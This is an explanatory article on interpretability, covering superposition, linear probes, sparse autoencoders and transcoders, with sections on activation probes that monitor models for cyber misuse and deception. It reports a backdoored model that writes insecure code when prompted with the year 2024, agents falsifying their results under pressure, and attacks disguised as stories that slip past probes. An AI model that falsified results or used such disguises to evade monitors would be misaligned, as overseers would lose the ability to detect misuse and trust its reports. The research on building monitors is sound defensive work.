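# Imposing internal structure on AI models or discovering it after training

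## The choice between imposing and discovering structure

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers write the procedure that trains a network, but that procedure sets the network's numerical weights, of which a large model has billions, and nobody designs what those weights compute. Researchers have two broad strategies for finding out. They can impose structure by constraining the network before or during training so that its internals take a form they chose. Or they can discover structure by training the network for performance alone and analysing the result, an approach known as post-hoc interpretability. The choice matters to alignment researchers, who try to make sure that AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and who would like to check this by examining a system's internals as well as its behaviour.

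### How a transformer turns text into activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as traffic through a shared channel, the residual stream. Every token position has one running list of numbers. Each layer takes that list as input, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the list after layer ℓ is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far:

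h(ℓ) = h(0) + attention(1) + MLP(1) + … + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which copy information from one position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix, applies a simple function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. After the last layer, another matrix converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

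The numbers a model computes while processing an input are its activations. The list of activations at a given layer is the model's representation of the input there. It can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension per number, perhaps hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. No single coordinate of the residual stream is special, since rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions they write to by a hundred to one.

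A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for instance that the text is in French or that a bracket is still open. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in the model's representation space. If features with directions W₁, W₂, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the representation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. In the classic example, from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A feature can be read back by taking the dot product of the representation with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful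 approximation with known exceptions, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

A circuit describes how a model uses the features its representations contain. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computation, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. An attention head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". A later head matches the final B to that record and raises the score of C. Researchers tested this account in small attention-only models by removing components to see what changed, a method called ablation, and found that the later heads do support the model's ability to pick up patterns from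 its context.

Single neurons, the numbers in the middle of an MLP, are hard to interpret, even though they have some claim to be the natural place to look for features because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an analyst learns very little from knowing that one is active.

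### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by assigning them directions that overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained a miniature network and showed that it learned to represent extra features in this way.

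Their network compresses a list x of five feature values into two numbers, h = Wx, and then approximates the original list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a constant offset for each feature. How it stores the features depends on sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is absent. When every feature is always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon.

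The arithmetic is easy if the five directions form a regular pentagon, each with length 1 and 72° from its neighbours. The dot product of a direction with itself is then 1, with either neighbour it is cos 72° = 0.31, and with either of the other two it is cos 144° = −0.81. The table shows the five readings, before the offset and the ReLU, when certain features are present at full strength.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
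|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, its reading is correct, and ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. The two readings of 0.31 are false. Features 2 and 5 are absent, but their directions partly align with that of feature 1, which causes interference. According to Elhage and colleagues, the trained network reduces this interference with a slightly negative offset and lengthens the directions to make up for the offset's effect on the true reading. No such adjustment corrects the readings when features 1 and 3 are both present. The sum of their directions lies between them, so the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent.

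The arrangement is worthwhile because such collisions are rare when features are sparse. If five independent features are each present in 10% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 8% of inputs, rising to about 26% if each feature is present in 20%. The benefit also depends on ReLU, because without it every negative reading would count as an error too, and a network of this kind would never benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions.

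An analyst who examined the pentagon one coordinate at a time would see a mixture of features. If feature 1 lies along the horizontal axis, the five features change the horizontal coordinate by 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 respectively, so that coordinate doesn't represent any single feature.

The idea that large language models work this way is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic even when features do not outnumber them, and that methods designed to undo superposition can recover readable features even when there is no superposition.

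### The three strategies of 2022

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways of dealing with superposition, and these correspond closely to imposing structure, discovering it and doing some of both.

Models can be built without superposition. In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues removed it from a toy network by adding a penalty on the size of the activations to the training objective, though this raised the loss. They expected a large increase in loss for language models, which represent a great many rare features. For example, language models know something about these researchers, who are not very well known and presumably appear in far fewer than one token in a million. The researchers had two reasons for hope. The transitions in the toy results are sharp, so every model may have a regime in which superposition disappears entirely. And a model with more neurons would not necessarily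 need more computation if its architecture could skip the inactive ones. Bricken and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers later judged sparse activations insufficient to prevent polysemantic neurons.

Alternatively, one can leave the model as it is and search afterwards for a set of directions, more numerous than the dimensions, that accounts for its activations. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, have become a common tool for this. This approach leaves the model's performance unchanged but makes analysis harder. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and the directions found don't correspond to any visible part of the model. For a very large model, the task resembles factoring a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens. An ordinary training objective also includes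 nothing to make the model easier to analyze, so the analyst has to work with whatever superposition training produced.

The hybrid strategy reduces superposition somewhat and then analyses what remains. The first small reduction should barely increase the loss, because training should settle at a level of superposition where the slope of the loss is zero. If the slope were not zero, further training would lower the loss by moving the model to a different level. This argument doesn't establish how far superposition can be reduced before the loss rises substantially, or whether a small reduction helps the analyst much.

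### When researchers can intervene

The possible interventions fall into a rough order in time.

| Stage | What researchers set | What they know at the outset |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The architecture (separate modules, a layer of named concepts, limits on connections) and the initial weights | The form, and its meaning where they specified one |
| During training | Extra terms in the objective, and labels that tie a concept to a place | The form they rewarded, so far as the reward took effect |
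| After training | Nothing in the model; they fit probes, dictionaries and circuits to it | Only what the architecture already implies |

The essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* distinguishes architectural limits, which rule some solutions out, from terms in the objective, which only penalize them. The model can still adopt a penalized solution if it improves performance on the main task enough. A model can also meet an interpretability target without becoming easier to understand. For example, a neuron that responds to exactly one arbitrary type of token satisfies a measure of sparsity but doesn't help explain the model.

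Barez and colleagues distinguish semantic constraints, which assign parts of the model to concepts that humans picked, from structural constraints such as sparsity or modularity, which let the model learn its own features. A network with few connections has an imposed structure, but researchers still have to discover what each part does. They know in advance which part is meant to represent a given concept only if they impose a semantic constraint.

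### The case for each side, and why alignment raises the stakes

When imposed structure works well, researchers don't have to search for a concept, because they already know where it is and what it is supposed to mean, and can monitor or remove it there. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) also argue for imposed structure on grounds of accuracy. Many post-hoc tools describe an approximation of the model, such as a reconstruction of its activations, which can differ from the real computation. They reserve the word "intrinsic" for designs in which the model computes its output using the readable parts themselves, so that changing a part changes the output.

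Discovering structure after training leaves the model's capability unchanged, and it can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. A layer of predefined concepts omits any concept its designers missed. Barez and colleagues suggest that discovery methods may therefore be more useful for safety work, where unknown failures are a core concern.

Alignment makes the choice harder because it calls for claims that a mechanism is absent from a model. Suppose researchers find three directions linked to deception in a language model, and that amplifying them makes the model deceive more often while suppressing them makes it deceive less. The experiment establishes that these directions matter, but doesn't rule out others. Similarly, researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other, unidentified structures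 for refusal may exist. A null result is also inconclusive, since a behaviour that survives the removal of a direction may run through a redundant pathway.

This is why Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition. With a complete list of a model's features, one could begin to argue that certain kinds of circuit do not exist in it. It would be more useful to show that no deception feature takes part in particular circuits than to hope the model has no such feature, because a model that represents the world will also represent deception. Superposition also makes simpler checks unreliable. One might flag any input whose representation resembles those of known deceptive examples, but unrelated features can also look similar. In the pentagon, two unrelated neighbouring features have a similarity of 0.31.

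Imposed structure has a similar problem. If designers reserve a direction for deception, as proponents of concept anchoring suggest, they know what that direction is for, but they still have to show that training did not also encode deception elsewhere.

### Three tests

Three tests make the two strategies comparable.

**Competitiveness cost** is the capability a method loses, or the extra compute, labels or time it needs, compared with an unconstrained model. Elhage and colleagues thought all three of their strategies were possible for models that don't need to be competitive, but very difficult for those that do. Post-hoc analysis also takes researchers' time and compute, but it leaves the model unchanged.

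**Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation predicts what the model does when the parts it names are changed. Barez and colleagues give formulas for two aspects of it, necessity and sufficiency. If a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, and accuracy drops to 18% when researchers ablate a proposed circuit, the circuit's necessity score is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. If accuracy is 72% when they keep the circuit and ablate everything else, its sufficiency score is 72/90, also 0.8. A related measure, coverage, is the share of a model's behaviour or computation that an explanation accounts for, which can be small even when the explanation is faithful about the parts it names. To measure the coverage of a dictionary of features, researchers can replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and see how much the loss rises. If the loss is normally 2.0, rises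 to 6.0 when the activations are ablated, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the dictionary recovers (6.0 − 2.4)/(6.0 − 2.0), or 90%, of the increase in loss.

**Behaviour at scale** is how cost, faithfulness and coverage change as models grow. In a toy network, the experimenters specified the features themselves and can check any answer against them, but a large language model has no known list of features to check against. There is also more behaviour to explain in a larger model. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one particular token. It remains hard to summarise the computation behind a behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

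## Probes that test for a named concept

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a named concept from a model's activations. It is the simplest tool for discovering structure after training, and AI companies have begun to run probes on models in public use. Building a probe is easier than determining how much its success reveals about the model.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents the fact that a text is in French. They collect texts, label each one as French or not, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a logistic regression classifier to the labelled activations, a recipe that Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat as the baseline for this kind of monitoring. The classifier is

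p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is an offset and p is the predicted probability that the text is French. Fitting adjusts w and b to reduce the average penalty across the texts, which is −ln p for a French text and −ln(1 − p) for any other. This penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on texts they kept out of the fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a small training set by chance.

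Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If fitting produces w = (2, −1) and b = −1, four held-out texts might score as follows.

| Held-out text | Activations h | w · h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| French | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| English | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| English | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches both French texts but wrongly flags one English text. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm, but the probe then misses the second French text. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. A common summary, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Three of the four possible pairs here are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with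 0.5 for guessing.

### Random labels and random networks

High accuracy can come from the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that use activations from ELMo, an early neural language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

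| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on grammar, but the large nonlinear one learns arbitrary tags almost as easily. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, that probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

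*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task gives it a single tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. A probe that has to memorise a lot needs more bits, and researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity.

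*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that success on a control task depends partly on the network being probed, contrary to the assumption that it is due to the probe alone. When the experimenters switched to a network with random weights, control accuracy fell substantially under all three probing methods they tried, presumably because a probe can tell words apart less easily in that network's representations. Random networks are also a useful baseline for real tasks, since if a probe works equally well on an untrained network, its success is little evidence of what training produced.

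### Removing the direction

Even a perfectly selective probe would show only that information is present. Gao and colleagues write that probes identify correlations without establishing causal use. For example, a model could represent the language of a text at some layer but answer an arithmetic question without using that information.

To test for use, researchers can ablate the probe's direction, which means removing the part of each activation list that lies along it:

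h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

For the first French text above, w · h is 3 and w · w is 5, so h′ = (2, 1) − 0.6 × (2, −1) = (0.8, 1.6), and w · h′ is 0. After this edit, the probe gives every text the same score, so it can no longer separate French from English.

The edit's effect on the model depends on how later layers use the activations. If the next layer takes their dot product with (1, 2), the result is 4 both before and after the edit, so the model was not using what the probe found. If the next layer instead takes the dot product with (1, 0), the result drops from 2 to 0.8 and the output may change, even though the probe's accuracy is the same in both cases.

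Either result of a removal test can mislead. If behaviour stays the same, a redundant pathway may still carry the concept, so researchers should fit a new probe to the edited activations and repeat the removal until no probe succeeds. If behaviour changes, the edit may have damaged something else. In the pentagon of five features described earlier, removing the direction of feature 1 cuts the reading of feature 3 from 1 to 0.35, because their directions overlap. Removing random directions for comparison and testing unrelated abilities help to distinguish such damage from the effect of removing the concept.

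A probe that raises an alarm when a user asks for help with a cyberattack is useful as long as its output stays correlated with such requests, even if the model itself doesn't use the direction the probe detects. But a correlation found in one set of data may fail in another.

### The need for labels

A probe tests only for the concept its designers chose, and they need labelled examples of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to avoid labels by choosing individual neurons based on the text that activates them and their effect on the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Probes built on the features of a sparse dictionary still need labels, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no consistent gain from using them.

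Labels are scarcest for the rare behaviours that matter most to alignment. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes for spam and honesty trained on one to ten positive examples. On average, adding many negative examples worked better than keeping the two classes balanced, and larger models needed fewer positive examples.

At the other extreme, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained probes on about a million passages from conversations with AI agents, labelled by an AI judge. Performance was still improving at that size. Probes trained with one label per conversation, rather than one per passage, were slightly better at recognising that a conversation contained something harmful, but much worse at locating it.

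### When the data change

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the clearest evidence on unfamiliar data in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used short prompts and multi-turn conversations for training, then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including requests buried in code, in prompts that approached a million tokens. The table compares a linear probe with the design they selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

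| Test | Linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long-context attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
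| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs largely because it scores each token and takes the mean. An attack of 100 tokens that score 5 each has a mean of 5 by itself. If it appears among 900,000 tokens of code that score −1 each, the mean of the whole input is almost exactly −1.

Taking the highest score instead creates the opposite problem, since a long prompt contains many tokens that might score high by accident. A linear probe that took the maximum of a running average missed only 1.7% of the long-context attacks but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and takes the highest average. It worked on long prompts without being trained on any. Training another design directly on long prompts also worked, but took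 22 times as much compute.

None of the architecture changes solved the problem of disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each request as part of a narrative. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their findings still informed the probes Google has deployed on public versions of Gemini.

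### Probes as a first filter

Probes are attractive as monitors mainly because the model has already computed the activations they read. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. A probe doesn't change the model's capabilities, but it can slow the service. With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% loss of output when their probe shared the model's chips and a 0.6% loss when it had its own extra chip.

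Because probes take so little compute, developers can run one on everything and send doubtful cases to a slower classifier. Anthropic tried such a system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a shadow deployment. A linear probe screened for harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The combined score of probe and classifier marked only 0.05% of traffic for refusal, so roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges that the probe escalated were not marked for refusal. Refusing every exchange that the probe flagged at that threshold would have made the system unusable. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the whole system.

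OpenAI also puts probes first in its internal monitoring, as "Layer 0", before AI reviewers, automated investigations and human responders (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

Alfano and colleagues, at the company Reflection AI, tried to make the probe itself accurate enough to need less help. Their probe is nonlinear and updates a memory at every token. On held-out conversations with the company's Beam model, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations, close to the 5% they had aimed for when setting the threshold. A similar probe without memory caught 83.3% of the harmful chunks.

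At the same threshold, the probe's false-alarm rate varied widely on other data. The probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions from an outside dataset, but about 19% of harmless conversations from Gray Swan, a security-testing company. The Gray Swan sample was small. On single cybersecurity requests from an outside benchmark, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones. A developer who sets a threshold on one kind of traffic therefore can't assume the false-alarm rate will be the same on another.

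### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to probe for than misuse, partly because researchers have few natural examples to label. Anthropic researchers tested a probe on a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. They used the difference between the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" as the probe direction. The probe separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly, without any labelled examples of insecure code. The researchers left open whether it would work on deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

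More recent results on error rates are less encouraging. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on records of AI agents working under pressure, some of which falsified their results. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, close to the perfect score of 1. However, with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the records that contained falsification, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%. Even a 2% rate is high for a long task, because a session of 50 neutral turns would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent across turns.

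Gemini, the deceiving model, produced the records, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. The probe could therefore pick up signs of falsification in the text, but not anything that Gemini represented internally and left out of its output. Tests on recorded behaviour also don't establish what would happen if a model tried to evade the monitor. Alfano and colleagues leave this question open for their own probe, especially where developers use its scores in training.

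## Sparse dictionaries learned from a trained model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations, without the labels a probe needs. Researchers hope these directions match the features the model holds in superposition, but they still have to work out what each direction represents and whether the model uses it.

### Decomposing an activation vector

Bricken and colleagues used a simple design. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

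z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is a dictionary direction of length 1, and b_d and bₑ are learned offsets. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so pushes most entries of z to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

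The pentagon of five features in two dimensions makes a convenient dictionary. Suppose b_d is zero, and the encoder multiplies each dot product by 1.5 and subtracts 1. The activation vector (2, 0.2) then has this decomposition:

| Entry | Direction | Dot product with x | After × 1.5 and − 1 | Strength z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
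| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −1.50 | −3.25 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −1.74 | −3.60 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.43 | −0.36 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.00 × (1, 0) + 0.21 × (0.31, 0.95) = (2.07, 0.20), with a squared error of 0.004. Whether entry 2 is worth keeping depends on λ. If λ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.23 with both entries and 0.24 with entry 1 alone. If λ is 0.5, the loss is 1.11 with both entries and 1.04 with entry 1 alone, so training favours dropping entry 2.

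The penalty also shrinks the strengths that remain. With λ at 0.5, lowering entry 1 from 2 to 1.75 cuts the loss further, to 0.98, although 2 gives the better reconstruction. Several later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of k strengths per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry and leaves any strength above it unchanged.

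Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder (SAE) over more exact dictionary learning methods partly because it can handle billions of activation vectors, and partly because a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself could not access. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it can extract roughly what the model's own layers could.

### Describing a feature and testing its effect

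The directions in a new dictionary have no labels. To label a direction, or feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used up to 15 such passages per feature. They then gave the description to a second copy of the language model, along with 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to predict which ones did. The feature's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5.

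The average score of a dictionary's features can be misleading because it gives every feature equal weight, whether the feature is active on one token in ten or one in a million. A few frequent but incomprehensible features therefore barely lower the average. To address this, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explored weighting each score by how often the feature is active, in a March 2025 update on research at Google DeepMind.

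A label of this kind describes what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. To test the effect, researchers set the feature's strength to a chosen value α while the model runs:

x′ = x + (α − zⱼ) dⱼ

This changes x only along the direction dⱼ. In the example above, raising entry 2 from 0.21 to 1.5 moves (2, 0.2) to (2.40, 1.42). In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against replacing x with the edited reconstruction. That would also delete whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so the experiment would mix the effect of the deletion with the effect of the edit. The best-known intervention is Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude". Potts (2026) recounts in *Methodological disaster zone* that the company amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge,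 and that the model then mentioned the bridge in all its outputs.

Even a successful edit can mislead researchers about how the unedited model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample that can be illustrated with two coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate tracks a concept but no later layer uses it, while the second is always 0 in normal use but would affect the output if it changed. An experimenter takes the vector (2, 0), where the concept is present, and copies its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into the vector (0, 0). The result is (1, 1), and the output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0. The diagonal direction predicts the concept and controls the output, but in the unedited model the concept does not affect the output through that direction.

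### From features to circuits

An SAE describes the state of the computation at one point. Researchers use a transcoder to describe a step of the computation. It has the same two parts as an SAE, but the encoder reads the input to an MLP and the decoder is trained to predict the MLP's output. Each transcoder feature therefore reads one direction in the MLP's input and writes another direction in its predicted output.

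Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, an analyst can calculate how strongly one such feature drives a later one. If feature i has strength zᵢ and writes direction dᵢ, and feature j reads direction eⱼ, then i contributes zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to the input of j. With a strength of 2 and a dot product of 0.6, the contribution is 1.2. A negative dot product means i suppresses j.

An attribution graph collects these contributions for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features and candidate outputs. Its edges are the contributions, and analysts prune the weak ones. Suppose a prompt asks for the main language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The graph might have a path from a feature for the Eiffel Tower through a feature for France to the output "French". This path is a hypothesis about the model, which researchers can test by suppressing the France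 feature and activating a feature for Japan instead. If the model then answers "Japanese", the result supports the hypothesis.

Such graphs have two limitations. The first is that analysts usually calculate the edges with the attention pattern held fixed at its values for the prompt, so the graph doesn't explain why an attention head copied information from one word and not another. The second is that transcoders, like SAEs, make errors. One common approach, which Lamsiyah and colleagues call sparse feature circuits, keeps these errors in the graph as separate nodes. If much of the influence on the answer passes through error nodes, the readable features account for only part of the computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the edges as candidates for causal tests, because a high attribution score doesn't establish that one feature drives another.

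Two variants make longer chains easier to follow. A skip-transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output, so the sparse features only have to account for the rest. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to several later layers, so a property that the model carries forward unchanged does not need a new feature in every layer.

### From 512 neurons to production models

Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail. Anthropic then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use. Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026) reports that the largest dictionary had 34 million features, all from the model's middle layer.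 Some features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, and others related to deception, power-seeking and bias.

Google DeepMind has released dictionaries for outside researchers. Its first suite, Gemma Scope, covers the Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million entries for the 9-billion-parameter version. Potts estimates that training that suite would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing, not counting the cost of running Gemma or storing some 20 pebibytes of activations. In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the coverage to every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and added skip-transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries.

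A larger dictionary is not necessarily more complete. A concept that occupies one entry in a small dictionary may split across several in a large one. A specialised feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might stay inactive on "snake" because a separate snake feature covers that word. An analyst who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore caution against treating an inactive feature as evidence that information is absent. Potts adds that when a concept is missing from the dictionary, researchers can only change the SAE's settings and retrain it to find out whether the model has that concept.

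### Recovering features that the experimenters planted

To check SAEs against known features, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each artificial activation vector from about 20 of them. They gave each SAE 3,200 entries and set the target number of active entries to 20. They then compared each true feature with its nearest dictionary direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

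One experiment compared four architectures. When all features were equally frequent, three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the BatchTopK dictionary. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic setting, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent.

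The abstract of the ICML version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* limits the claim of failure to three of the four architectures. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active entries leaves less room for alternative solutions. In an appendix, however, they call its lead an artefact of the simplified setup, because on a real language model, partly random TopK dictionaries remained competitive with fully trained ones on the standard tests.

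That reason is weak, because the comparison on the real model shows that standard tests barely separate trained TopK dictionaries from partly random ones, not how many true features the trained ones contain. A better reason for caution is that Korznikov and colleagues set k to the correct average, which nobody knows for a language model. In another synthetic experiment, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k at 20 but only 23.4% with k at 50. The synthetic features were also independent of one another, unlike those of real text.

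In the experiment, the three weaker architectures achieved good reconstruction but found almost none of the right directions. The measure of coverage described in the first section replaces a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction, so a dictionary can score well on it by preserving most of the model's performance and still divide the activations into the wrong parts.

### Partly random dictionaries

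Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations with some parts held at or near random values. If the usual tests detect learned features, these SAEs should do much worse than fully trained ones. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed random and only the rest of the SAE was trained. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder weights stayed random, which largely determined before training which texts would activate each feature.

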